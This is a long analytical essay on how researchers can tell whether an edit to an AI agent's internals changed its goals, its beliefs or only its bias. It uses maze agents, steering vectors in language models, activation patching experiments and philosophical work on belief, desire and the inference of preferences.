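If an edited agent turns away from coal to fetch stone, then builds a crossing to reach the coal, it is choosing its actions for what they lead to. But the edit may have changed what the agent believes rather than what it wants. An agent that still wanted diamonds but mistook coal for diamonds would build the same crossing.

In the ring-shaped corridor, a belief edit can produce the same behavior as a goal edit. Object A is two steps to the left of the junction, B is two steps to the right, and the unedited agent wants A. Suppose a researcher leaves that goal alone but edits the agent's belief by changing its map to show A where B is. On this map, A is two steps away by the right and six by the left, so the agent goes right with probability 0.982, as does an agent that wants B. If she builds the wall in the right-hand corridor,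 both agents go left with probability 0.881.

We can see why by splitting the agent's calculation into two steps:

destination = map(goal)

score of a direction = −(number of steps to the destination that way)

The goal edit replaces A with B in the first line, so the agent looks up B and gets the right-hand square. The belief edit changes the map's entry for A to that same square, which the agent then gets when it looks up A. The second line receives the same input in both cases, so the two agents will respond identically to any change in the walls. An agent that finds new routes after an edit therefore doesn't show that the edit changed its goal.

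Moving the objects sometimes distinguishes the two agents. If the belief edit placed A at a fixed square on the agent's map, the deceived agent will still go right after A and B swap places, and its false belief will now be true. The agent that wants B will go left. But if the belief edit makes the agent mistake B for A wherever B is, the deceived agent will go left too.

### Tests for a false belief

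One test is to let the run continue after the agent reaches B. An agent that wants B will stop there because it has what it wants. The deceived agent finds B where it expected A. It can't turn round in the corridor, so if it keeps looking, it will walk four more squares and reach A after six steps in all. If the run ends as soon as the agent touches B, the two agents will look the same.

The agent also has to be able to correct its mistake. If the edit rewrites the map at every step, the map will always show A on the square where the agent is standing, and the agent may stay there. It is better to overwrite the map once and let the agent update it from what it sees. The researcher should also mislead an unedited agent by ordinary means, such as swapping the objects after it has looked at them. Some agents may stop when they don't find what they expected, and she needs to know whether hers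 does before she interprets the edited agent's behaviour.

Outcome devaluation can distinguish the two agents before they arrive. The researcher makes A worthless in a different setting, with the edit off so that the agent can't confuse the two objects, and then switches the edit back on at the junction. The deceived agent was going right only to get A, so it no longer has a reason to prefer either direction. The agent that wants B still goes right. If she devalues B instead, the deceived agent should still go right and the other agent should have no preference. She should run both versions, because an agent that goes right in both may have a bias, or a destination that the edit holds fixed.

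A third test works because an agent can use a belief about A for any purpose that involves A. Suppose the researcher can tell the agent to avoid A, so that it prefers the direction in which A is farther away. The deceived agent's map puts A on the right, so it goes left with probability 0.982 and walks into the real A. The goal-edited agent has a correct map and goes right.

| Test | Agent that wants B | Agent that takes B for A |
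|---|---|---|
| It reaches B | Stops | Keeps looking for A |
| A loses its value | Still goes right | Has no preference |
| B loses its value | Has no preference | Still goes right |
| The researcher tells it to avoid A | Goes right | Goes left |

The self-driving car illustrates the last test. If its map shows the station at the bakery's address, the car will keep off Mill Street when we tell it to avoid the crowds at the station. It will also give passengers the wrong arrival time for their trains. A car with a correct map and the bakery as its destination will make neither mistake.

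### Direction of fit

Philosophers have tried to say in general terms how a belief differs from a desire. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, begin with an example that Elizabeth Anscombe published in 1957. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his own list, he has made a mistake in what he bought, but if they don't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. Later writers called this a difference in direction of fit, meaning that a belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is supposed to make the world fit it.

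The philosopher Michael Smith tried to make the distinction between beliefs and desires more precise in 1994. He proposed, roughly, that they respond differently to a perception that contradicts them. If someone sees that a door is open, a belief that it is shut will tend to disappear, but a desire for it to be shut will tend to remain and dispose the person to shut it.

The arrival test uses the same idea. The belief edit put "A is on the right" into the deceived agent's map, and seeing B on the right should remove that belief. The goal edit made the other agent want to reach B, and seeing that it hasn't reached B yet gives it no reason to stop wanting to.

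Sobel and Copp argue that Smith's proposal fails as a definition. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road still believes that the road is dry. A perception removes a belief only if the person believes the perception is accurate, so the definition of belief would be circular. Some beliefs, such as the belief that 2 + 2 = 4, also withstand any appearance to the contrary. Sobel and Copp add that some desires disappear too easily to fit the definition, such as the desire of a fair-weather fan who wants a team to win until it starts losing.

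Another version of the idea is that we should change our beliefs to fit the world and change the world to fit our desires. Sobel and Copp reply that this assumes beliefs can be true while desires can only be satisfied, which is the difference the account was meant to explain.

Similar problems can arise in edited networks. If a researcher reapplies an edit at every step, no evidence can remove the edited state. Smith's test would then count that state as a desire, even if it only records that A is on the right. Conversely, an agent with a new goal may act like the fair-weather fan and give up on B as soon as B proves hard to reach. It will then look like an agent that has corrected a false belief.

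But a test can be useful without giving a definition. The researcher can first check that the unedited agent corrects its map after the same kind of look, and that it doesn't give up on A when A is hard to reach. If she can't switch the edit off, she can rely on the instruction to avoid A, since that test works even when the agent can't correct its map.

### Did the mouse see cheese that wasn't there?

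Mini and colleagues made a simulated mouse walk past its cheese by changing one activation in a channel that tracks where the cheese is. Perhaps the mouse still wanted cheese, and the edit only changed where the network located it.

Their patching experiments fit this reading. When they replaced the cheese-tracking activations with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network behaved as if the cheese had moved. The mouse went to the new location if that location was near the top-right corner, but usually went to the corner instead if the location was at the bottom right. Real cheese also attracts the mouse less when the cheese is far from that corner, so we would expect the same of a patched-in cheese location.

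Moving the real cheese redirects the mouse more reliably than the edit does, but we wouldn't say it gives the mouse a new goal. If the edit only imitates the effect that moving the cheese would have halfway through the network, it is hard to see why it should count as a goal edit either.

The cheese vector supports the perceptual reading more directly. Write h(cheese) for the activations when the mouse is at its starting square and the cheese is in the picture, and h(no cheese) for the activations at the same square without it. Subtracting the vector at that square gives

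h(cheese) − [h(cheese) − h(no cheese)] = h(no cheese)

The later layers depend only on these activations, so on the first step the edited network must act exactly as if there were no cheese. Its behavior on other squares has to be tested, because the unedited activations change as the mouse moves while the vector stays the same.

In their appendix C.2, Mini and colleagues compare subtracting the vector with removing the cheese, across whole mazes. The mouse behaved the same way in both conditions in two of their examples, but not in a third. The vector also works in other mazes only when their cheese is in nearly the same place. Mini and colleagues conclude that the vector probably hides cheese at a particular location, although the third example shows that it has other effects too.

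This would also explain why adding the vector didn't make the mouse keener on cheese. If the network has already detected the cheese, a stronger signal that it is there won't necessarily make the cheese more attractive. The mouse's existing preference for cheese could also explain the lack of effect.

The top-right vector, which is the difference between activations in mazes with a more and a less open corner, is harder to interpret. Mini and colleagues' main text and appendix give opposite orders for the subtraction. In the appendix's version, adding the vector adds whatever the network computes when the corner is open, so the mouse might head there because the network represents the corner as reachable. Mini and colleagues suggest instead that the vector raises the priority of going there. The vector often works in other mazes, so it can't depend entirely on a false belief about one gap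 in one wall, but a more general false belief that the corner is open could still explain the result.

### States that describe and direct at once

The perceptual reading assumes that the network has a desire for cheese that stays the same while its belief about the cheese changes. But the network may not have separate desires and beliefs. Millikan (1995) argues in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that some states both describe a situation and direct a response to it. She named them after the Doctor Dolittle animal that faces both ways.

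Her first example is the call a hen makes to her chicks when she finds food. The call means both "here's food now" and "come here and eat". It leads directly to the action, so the chick goes wherever the hen has found food. The chick presumably doesn't first form a belief that there is food, combine it with a desire to eat and conclude that it should go.

In Millikan's account, a state is directive because its function is to guide whatever uses it into bringing about what the state represents. A state's function is roughly what states of its type have done that explains why they keep being produced. A state is descriptive because whatever uses it can rely on it to do the user's job only if the state is true, not because the state has a special function. For instance, a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help someone stay dry, or work out whether Susan has returned the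 umbrella, but it does either reliably only if the umbrella is there.

To use a pure belief or a pure desire, an animal must be able to combine facts with goals and draw practical conclusions from them. Pushmi-pullyu states don't require this ability, so Millikan considers them more primitive than pure beliefs and desires. She denies that they are just a belief and a desire joined together.

A system can have an internal map without having separate beliefs and goals. Millikan cites evidence that when a bee follows another bee's dance, it marks the nectar's location on a map in its head. If the bee only ever uses the mark to fly there and collect nectar, she counts the mark as a pushmi-pullyu representation, one that both describes where the nectar is and directs the bee to it.

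Channel 55 in the maze network, with its patch of positive numbers at the cheese, looks very much like that mark. In training, reaching the cheese earned the mouse its only reward and ended the episode. The mouse never had to use the cheese's location for anything else, such as avoiding it. If we apply Millikan's idea to the network, the activation means both "the cheese is here" and "go here", so editing it changes both, just as a hen that calls where there is no food both misinforms her chicks and sends them to the wrong place.

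The activation tracks the cheese, but this doesn't show that it is a belief, a state that only describes the environment. A state that directed the mouse to the cheese would have to track the cheese too. Ward (2026) argues that philosophers of representation have concentrated on states that describe the environment, such as those that detect edges or flies, although neuroscientists also attribute content to motor commands and error signals.

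In the two-step calculation at the junction, the map and the goal are separate, and together they determine the destination. The maze network may represent only the destination. Editing that destination sends the agent to the same place as editing a goal or a belief would, but it isn't purely a goal edit or a belief edit.

The current evidence fits this second reading of the maze network better. The first requires a desire for cheese separate from the cheese's location, and Mini and colleagues' experiments don't isolate one.

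A researcher could also check how the edit affects the network's estimate of future reward. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, normally teaches a network to make this estimate as well as to choose actions, and the estimate would also use the cheese's location. If the edit makes the estimate rise as the mouse approaches the chosen square, the network is predicting a reward there as well as sending the mouse there, which would support the perceptual reading. If the estimate still depends on the real cheese, the edit probably changed only where the mouse goes.

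The difference between changing what a system wants and changing what it believes matters when the system uses the same information in several ways. We could get the self-driving car to the bakery by making it believe the station is there, but the false belief would also affect every other decision that involves the station, and the car might correct it when it arrived. For predicting the mouse's path, it may be enough to treat a motivation as just the part of the network that attracts the mouse to a place, normally where the cheese is, so that changing the place changes the motivation.

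### When the question has an answer

If a system's information and goals can vary separately, and it combines them to choose what to do, we can ask whether an edit changed a belief or a desire. Such a system can store the location of something it doesn't currently want, or want something it can't yet find. Millikan regards both abilities as more advanced than using simple pushmi-pullyu states.

Even a small system can keep what it wants separate from what it believes. The fruit fly has separate signals for its heading and its goal. These may be too simple to count as belief and desire, but an experimenter can still tell which signal she has changed. The maze network has millions of weights but may have no such division.

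Even a complex system doesn't have to separate what it wants from what it believes in every state. Millikan suggests that human intentions are pushmi-pullyu states, which both direct action and describe the world. If someone intends to be in Paris on Friday, her intention directs her to go, and she can also infer from it that she can't accept a dinner invitation at home that evening. So the question of whether an edit changed a want or a belief may have an answer for some of a system's states and not for others.

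A researcher could train a new maze network for which the question is more likely to have an answer. The mouse would have to reach an exit, in mazes with loops, and the colour of the border would determine what it should do about the cheese on the way. With a green border it would earn a reward for collecting the cheese before leaving, and with a red border it would lose points for touching it. The researcher would then edit the cheese-tracking activations in the same way under both colours:

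| What the edit changes | Green border | Red border |
|---|---|---|
| Where the network locates the cheese | Goes to the chosen square | Keeps away from the chosen square |
| The place the mouse is trying to reach | Goes to the chosen square | Goes to the chosen square |
| A pushmi-pullyu state used only for approaching cheese | Goes to the chosen square | Ignores the chosen square |

The chosen square should lie on the shortest route to the exit, so that the mouse has to take a detour to avoid it. The third result is possible because training might produce separate sets of channels for approaching and avoiding cheese, even though a single set could do both.

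## Steering language models: a changed answer and a changed state

In the proposed experiment with coloured borders, the researcher makes the same edit each time but changes what the network should do with the edited value. Shih and colleagues have run this kind of test on language models. They argue that an edit changes a model's state only if the model's later calculations use the edited value as that state.

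A calculator illustrates the difference between a changed state and a changed answer. If we change its running total from 12 to 20, it will show 25 when we add 5 and 27 when we add 7. If we jam the display at 25, it will show 25 both times. Someone who only added 5 couldn't tell the two faults apart.

### Changing the next move

Shih and colleagues trained a model from the Qwen family to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Each of the eight possible states combines one of four positions with a hidden bit (0 or 1). Every move changes the position and may also flip the hidden bit, depending on the move and the current position. The final position depends only on which moves the sequence contains, but the hidden bit also depends on their order, so the model has to track it along the way.

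The researchers made their edit just after the model had the current hidden bit in its text. They added the average difference between the activations for the two values of the bit, restricted to 16 directions that they had identified beforehand. The text still showed the original bit. Suppose that bit is 0 and the edit is meant to change it to 1:

| | Next move keeps the bit | Next move flips the bit |
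|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 1 |
| The edit changes the state to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The edit pushes the answer toward 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another. Control edits of the same kind, made in random directions or outside the 16 chosen directions, had this effect about 2% of the time.

The researchers then kept the edited state and swapped the next move for one that required the other bit. The model's answer matched the actual move roughly 79% of the time under the first set of rules and 84% under the second, which is 57 and 68 percentage points more often than it matched the alternative. An edit that only favoured one answer would not have produced these gaps.

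A patch from a real run could have carried over that run's next answer as well as its state. To check this, the researchers copied activations from runs whose next bit differed from the one the current move required. The model followed its own next move in 80% and 90% of cases, and the donor run's answer in the rest.

The effect depended on how the model had learned the task. A copy trained on the same moves and final answers, but without writing down the intermediate states, stayed at chance. A second model, from the Mistral family, learned to write them down and used the edited state in 93% and 94% of cases.

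When the Qwen model wrote the whole sequence itself, its final answer matched the edited state 72% of the time under the first set of rules and 85% under the second. After the edit, the model writes the altered next state into its text and can read it from there, so the edited activations don't have to preserve it.

These experiments are good evidence of a changed state, but that state is a record of where the researchers' sequence of moves has led, not a goal. In the terms used for the maze agents, this is a belief edit, since the model applies the usual rules to a false record of the current state. To test a goal in the same way, a researcher could give the model a target state and let it choose the moves. She would then edit its internal record of the target and check whether the model chose moves that led to the new target from each of several starting states.

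### Vectors far larger than the natural change

Shih and colleagues used steering vectors called function vectors for translation and past-tense verbs. To make one, researchers find the attention heads (parts of a network that carry information from one place in the text to another) that most help the model do a task, then average those heads' outputs over many examples. They steer the model by adding the result to its activations.

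If a function vector puts the model into the state it normally reaches when it does the task, a change of normal size should be enough. Shih and colleagues measured the normal change by comparing runs with correct examples to runs with shuffled ones. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At those sizes, they produced 54% and 82% of the effect of patching every later layer. When the researchers shrank them to the normal size, the effects fell to 0.7% and 1.7%.

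Copying the activations from a correct run at that one layer had almost no effect either (1.4% in Qwen and −1.5% in Llama). This shows that a vector can produce the right answer without recreating what the model normally computes at that point. There could still be a task state spread over several layers or located elsewhere in the text.

The researchers also tested whether the model converts the vector into a lasting task state. They added the vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had already used it to set up a separate state, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the subtraction removed the task-specific effect unless they made it late in the network. By that depth, unrelated vectors of the same length were also affecting the answer.

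The contrast also appears within the hidden-bit task. A function vector made the model give the target bit in 64% of new cases, not far below the 80% for the direct edit to the state. But at most about 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 directions that held the state. Later layers might still have turned the vector into the same state, and swapping the next move after this edit is one way to test this.

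### Swapping the labels

Suppose a model has to pick between two arbitrary labels, and the prompt defines which one stands for the correct answer. A vector that promotes the correct answer should push the model toward whichever label is correct, while a vector that promotes a particular output should push it toward the same label even when the prompt swaps their meanings.

Without steering, Qwen followed the labels assigned by the prompt on 93% of the pairs and Llama on 70%. Shih and colleagues then measured how much steering changed each model's preference for label 0 over label 1. They report the part of the change that follows the correct answer and the part that stays with the label. Adding and subtracting these gives the average change under each assignment:

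| | Label 0 is correct | Label 1 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| A vector that favours the correct answer | Positive | Negative |
| A vector that favours label 0 | Positive | Positive |
| Qwen's vectors | −1.41 | −0.78 |
| Llama's vectors | −0.03 | +0.48 |

The Qwen vectors pushed toward label 1 under both assignments. The Llama vectors had almost no effect under one assignment and pushed toward the wrong label under the other. Neither set acted like an instruction to give the correct answer.

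By this test, Qwen's vectors resemble a bias edit, although their push varied in size more than a constant shift would. Llama's vectors are harder to classify. Their effect depended on the assignment, so they weren't a fixed push on the final choice, but it didn't change with the assignment as it would if the vectors were aimed at the correct answer.

We can't conclude from this that every steering vector is a bias. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes the method as adding "a learned bias" to the activations, but "bias" here means a constant added to a calculation. That constant can still act as a destination if later layers use it as one. Braun also explains that the same vector can have a strong effect on one prompt and a negligible or opposite effect on another, so an average effect can hide many failures.

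Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, studied 1.4 million steered replies from three small models. They counted a reply as a success if it showed the intended concept, such as a formal tone or emojis, and still answered the prompt. Only about 11% to 23% of replies succeeded, depending on the model and the method. As they increased the strength of the vector, the success rate rose and then fell. In one example, a moderate push adds emojis to an explanation of machine learning, while a stronger one replaces the explanation with a string of emojis. A writer who wanted a cheerful explanation would stop after a few emojis, but the vector keeps pushing after the reply has plenty, though a vector that strong may also simply damage the model's ability to write.

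### Copying activations between two grids

When a model chooses its own moves, we can apply the tests for a goal to more of its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, as it navigates grids drawn in text. The model is prompted to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. It sees the whole grid and chooses one move at a time.

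The agent's performance didn't change significantly when the researchers mirrored or rotated the grids, which counts against a fixed preference for one direction. But a key could distract it, even with no door for the key to open. In grids with such a key, the agent picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its moves that weren't on a shortest path took it toward the key.

For the patching experiment, the researchers made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in where the agent or the goal square was. The two grids in a pair had different best moves, and the agent chose a best move in each. The researchers then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying them at a single layer didn't change the agent's action in any of 456 attempts across three layers and four places in the text.

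Copying the activations at every layer at once changed the action every time, but only when the researchers replaced the activations for the grid or those immediately before the answer. As a control, they copied activations between grids that called for the same move. The action stayed the same in all 144 attempts, so the patches weren't just scrambling the agent's choice.

Even so, the successful patches don't isolate a goal. Replacing the activations for the whole grid at every layer would change the action, but it would give the rest of the network nearly the same information as if it had read the other grid, including the agent's position, the goal's position and anything the network has worked out from them. Replacing the activations immediately before the answer would also change the action, but it may copy only the chosen move.

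A patch that makes the network place the goal square somewhere else is most naturally seen as an edit to a belief rather than to the goal, because the instruction in the prompt is still to reach the square marked as the goal.

A researcher could test what a smaller patch carries by choosing grids in which the recipient agent would have to move in a different direction from the donor to reach the donor's goal square. Suppose the donor agent goes right to reach a goal in the middle of the grid. In the recipient grid, the agent starts to the right of the middle, so it would have to go left to reach the same square. If the patched agent goes left, the patch carried over the goal's location. If it goes right, the patch probably carried over the move.

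The failure of the single-layer patches is also hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that the relevant information is spread across layers. If so, a patch at one layer could have changed some of the agent's information about the grid while copies in other layers still determined its move.

### Any new action, or the intended one

An edit may change an agent's action by confusing it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, therefore counted both how often an edit changed the action at all and how often it changed it to the one they intended. They used GPT-OSS-20B again, in a 9-by-9 grid where the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. They edited the activations for up to 12 tokens (short pieces of text) at the end of a stretch of the model's written reasoning, then made the model choose a move.

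A steering vector for a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, and so did a random vector of the same length. Copying a few activation dimensions from a run that favoured a different move never produced that move. Copying all the activations for the same tokens changed the move in 25.0% of cases and produced the other run's move in 20.8%.

When the copied activations changed the agent's action, the new action was the intended one 83% of the time (20.8 / 25.0). There are four possible moves, so an edit that only disrupted the choice, sending the agent to one of the other three at random, would produce the intended move about a third of the time. So the copied activations apparently carried information about the donor's choice. Skipping part of one layer changed the action in up to 29.2% of cases, but that edit had no intended action to compare with the result.

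But a patch can produce the intended action without producing the intended goal. If the donor moved right because its key was on the right, a patch that copied only "right" would count as a success, even though it wouldn't help the agent find a key on the left.

Editing the model's written reasoning worked much better. The researchers interrupted the reasoning partway through and added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was the correct move. When the model gave its eventual action a probability below 0.7, it switched to the suggested move every time. When that probability was at least 0.95, the model still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence of similar form changed its choice only 9.6% of the time.

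This sentence names a move, so it could work by giving the model a false belief about which move is best, or just by making one word more likely. A sentence that names a place would be a better test of a goal. If we added "I need to get to the bottom-left corner", the model would have to work out the moves itself, and we could change the walls to see whether it did.

An edit can also succeed without changing the action, because a language model doesn't always act on the information it has. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still chose to walk into it. Okcu and colleagues measure the problem as a belief-action gap:

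gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

They calculate both values from estimates of where the model thinks it is and how much it values each state. In their illustrative example, going up is worth 3.95 and going right is worth 2.47, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 1.48. In the experiment, the average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, although the probes then located the agent less accurately. The model therefore seems to have acted more consistently with its estimated beliefs and values without representing the grid more accurately.

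I would be wrong to lean on the exact values, though.

The estimated values come from the model's own choices. They predicted only 29% of its choices in new states before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves.

### Writing toward a later word

An output that is a single move or label gives a model little opportunity to choose means to an end. A rhyming poem gives it more, because the words early in a line have to lead to the rhyme at its end. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. The model appeared to prepare the rhyming word in advance. When the researchers replaced that word with a different target, the model rewrote the line to lead to the new word.

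Suppose a model is about to end a line with "light" and an edit changes the target to "kite". If the edit affected only the last word, the line might read "she opened the curtains to let in the kite". If the model were writing toward "kite", it would prepare for the word earlier in the line, for example by putting someone on a windy hill. The earlier words would then be means to a new end, as a goal edit requires, although that end is only a word and the model pursues it for only one line.

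An edit that pushes the model toward a topic could produce much the same line. If it makes all words related to kites more likely, "wind", "hills" and "string" will appear even if the model isn't selecting them to lead up to the last word.

*What's the plan?* (2026) describes the Claude experiment as qualitative and measures the effect in 23 open-weight models. Besides rhymes, it uses questions whose answers are nouns. If a model is going to answer "elephant", it has to write "an" first, but for "whale" it has to write "a". Steering vectors changed the planned answer and affected the words leading up to it.

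The article "an" is better evidence than a line full of windy hills, because its only connection to elephants is that it comes before the word. But the edit might still have raised the probability of "an" directly. To check, we could ask the model to put "big" before the animal's name. If the model is writing toward "elephant", it should now write "a big elephant", but if the edit only favours "an", it should still favour "an" before "big".

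Many models may not plan their rhymes this way. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the first line in models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But patching those activations showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on them. In that model, control over the rhyme passed from the first line's rhyming word to the end of the line at around layer 30.

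This doesn't necessarily contradict the steering results in *What's the plan?*, because a steering vector can have an effect that the model's natural activations don't have at the same place, as Shih and colleagues' oversized vectors did. Steering can therefore show that a model is able to write toward a new word without showing that it normally plans its lines that way.

Adding an obstacle would make the rhyme experiment a stricter test. After making the edit, a researcher could write the first few words of the second line herself, choosing words that don't lead naturally to the new target. A model that was writing toward "kite" should still end the line with that word. She should first check that the unedited model can reach its own rhymes from similarly awkward openings.

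### Returning to the topic under steering

Some models correct themselves while a researcher is still steering them. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models toward topics unrelated to the prompt. Sometimes a model began its answer off topic, broke off with a remark such as "wait, that's not right", and started again on the original subject. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted like this in 3.8% of cases, and smaller models did so less often.

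When a steered model restarts its answer, that is evidence that the edit pushed its output without replacing its task. The model resembles an agent that offsets a push on its actions. If the steering had made the new topic the model's only goal, it would have had nothing to correct in an answer on that topic.

The other 96.2% of cases don't show that the goal changed. The model may not have detected that it was off topic, or the steering may have been too strong to overcome. Some models may have returned to the subject without announcing it.

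A model could return to the original subject simply because the first few words it writes on that subject make more of the same likely. McKenzie and colleagues tested this explanation and found that it didn't fully account for the continued resistance. They also identified 26 internal features associated with the difference between on-topic and off-topic text. Setting these to zero reduced the rate of replies with more than one attempt by 25%, and they removed random features as a control. The 26 features therefore contribute to the corrections, but most of the repeated attempts still occurred without them.

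To test whether an edit changed the model's goal, a researcher could leave the edit on, insert a sentence about the old topic into the model's reply, and see whether the model breaks off and returns to the new topic. But a constant push toward the new topic would also bring it back, just as a constant push to the right can return a fly to the same heading. To tell the two apart, she would need to change the task so that the model had to write about something else before it could reach the new target.

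### No new multi-step goal yet

No published experiment from 2026 appears to show that editing a language-model agent's activations or weights gave it a new goal, and that the agent chose several steps in order to reach it.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) compares an edited agent with an unedited one on tasks they hadn't practised. In some situations the unedited agent second-guesses itself until it runs out of room to write, while the edited agent acts. The unedited agent wasted at least ten steps in a row in 31% of its episodes, compared with 22% for the edited agent. An agent that hesitates less will get further with whatever goal it already has, so these figures aren't evidence of a new goal.

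GPT-OSS-20B's grids would be a convenient place to try this. The researcher could leave the marked square as the goal in the prompt and look for an edit that makes the agent fetch the useless key more often than the unedited agent does. She would then put that key behind a locked door and place a second key, which opens the door, somewhere else. An agent that is merely drawn to the nearest key may collect the second key and stop there, but an agent that wants the first key should use the second to get through the door.

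She could also prompt an unedited agent to fetch the key behind the door. She could then compare its route with the edited agent's, move by move, as she changes the walls and the positions of the keys.

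## Whether the difference is one of kind or of degree

There are reasons to doubt that a sharp line separates goals from biases. They apply even if the edited agent and the agent told to fetch the key take the same route on every layout the researcher tries, a result that would probably lead her to conclude that she had edited a goal.

### Calling a push a goal

The simplest objection is that we can redescribe any bias as a goal. If a system has a goal whenever its actions maximise some score, then every consistent system has one, because we can award 1 point for whatever it does and 0 for anything else. By that definition, a car that pulls to the right has the goal of moving right, and a bias edit is a goal edit with an odd goal.

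The second premise is true, so a reply has to reject the first. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* summarises a review of the AI alignment literature by Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman. It lists a restricted space of goals as one property, because if anything can count as a goal, we learn nothing by calling a system goal-directed. A natural restriction is to count only outcomes that several actions could bring about. Reaching the bakery would then count as a goal, because the car can get there by turning left or right, depending on where it starts, but moving right would not, because no change to the roads would make a left turn a way of doing it.

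This restriction excludes some biases completely. Imagine a ring of eight squares, numbered clockwise, and a robot that always steps clockwise although it could step either way. We allow only goals about places, so each square has a fixed reward. Let V(s) be the total reward the robot can expect from square s onward. If clockwise is the better step from square 2, then V(3) must be greater than V(1). The same reasoning at squares 4, 6 and 8 gives

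V(1) < V(3) < V(5) < V(7) < V(1)

which is impossible. No set of rewards for squares can make the clockwise step better everywhere. A reward of 1 for each clockwise step would do it, but that rewards an action.

The restriction is less useful on an open grid, because we can describe the robot that drifts north-east as valuing squares more the further north-east they are. The researcher still needs a wall to show that the robot is only drifting.

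The researcher also has to decide what counts as an outcome. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) allows goals to include actions as well as states of the world, and a dancer's goal may well be a particular movement. If we include a count of right turns in our description of the car's state, a high count becomes an outcome too. The researcher therefore restricts what counts as an outcome according to what she wants to predict, and her verdict on an edit depends on that restriction. But if she lists the possible outcomes before the experiment, she can't invent a goal afterwards to make a failed edit count as a success.

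### One behaviour, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person's behaviour as the product of two unknowns. One is a reward function R, and the other is a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. Their argument has two premises:

- An observer can learn at most the policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation.
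- For any reward function, some planner turns it into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the same policy.

It follows that the policy alone doesn't rule out any reward function. Here are three of their pairs, applied to a car that drives to the bakery:

| Planner | Reward | What the car wants |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the car takes, 0 for the others | Each turn for its own sake |
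| Always produces this policy | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the car takes, 0 for the others | To avoid every turn it makes |

A more sensible pair combines a planner that finds short routes with a reward for reaching the bakery. But the car would behave the same way if it had a reward for staying away from the bakery and a planner that reliably did the opposite of what the reward favors.

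We can't single out the sensible pair by choosing the simplest one, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the program for the sensible pair produces the policy, so a program for the policy needn't be much longer. A little more code turns that policy into a planner that ignores its reward, so the program for the absurd pair is never much longer than the program for the sensible one. The mirror image adds only two minus signs.

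Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that in people the sensible pair is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify all our biases in detail. For example, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this part as a conjecture, and it may not hold for a simple maze agent. But even if the pairs were equally long, we couldn't identify the sensible one by choosing the simplest.

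The best reply is that an experimenter can change the agent's environment as well as watch its behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who can change where each action leads. In a single environment, many reward functions may fit an agent's behaviour. If the agent always acts optimally, the observer needs only a small number of well-chosen environments to recover its reward function as fully as possible. Most of the remaining ambiguity doesn't affect the agent's choices. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states always lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The exception is that the observer can never rule out an agent that is indifferent to everything and just happened to act this way.

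*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives an example of how much an intervention can add to observation. A medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each affects ordinary patients. Treatment 1 works for 60% of them and treatment 0 for 40%. Some patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. One internal model that fits all the earlier observations predicts that treatment 1 will now work for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Another model fits equally well but predicts 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0, so an AI with that model would switch to treatment 0. We can't tell from the AI's earlier choices which model it has, but we could find out by giving it simulated patients who take the drug.

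The reply is that interventions only add more behaviour to explain. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy, so their absurd planners already fit its behaviour in every maze she could build. Amin and Singh get a better result by assuming that the agent plans optimally, which she can't establish from behaviour alone.

I think the rejoinder is correct. The researcher can't infer a goal from behaviour without some assumption about the planner or the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough.

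To test an edit, a researcher only has to determine whether the reward or the planner changed, which requires less than finding out what a person wants. She can assume that a planner produces different policies for different rewards, which excludes the planner that ignores its reward. As in the reply to the redescription objection, she can also assume that rewards attach to outcomes, which excludes the two pairs that reward or penalise every turn.

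The mirror image is consistent with both assumptions, but it leads to the same conclusion about the edit. If the car's goal was to avoid the station and is now to avoid the bakery, its reward has still changed.

A critic could propose a planner that replaces "station" with "bakery" before it starts planning, so that the reward never changes. If that replacement persisted in every test, including the tests for a false belief, the car would still be choosing its turns because they lead to the bakery, which is all a goal edit requires.

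### Can anyone measure a goal?

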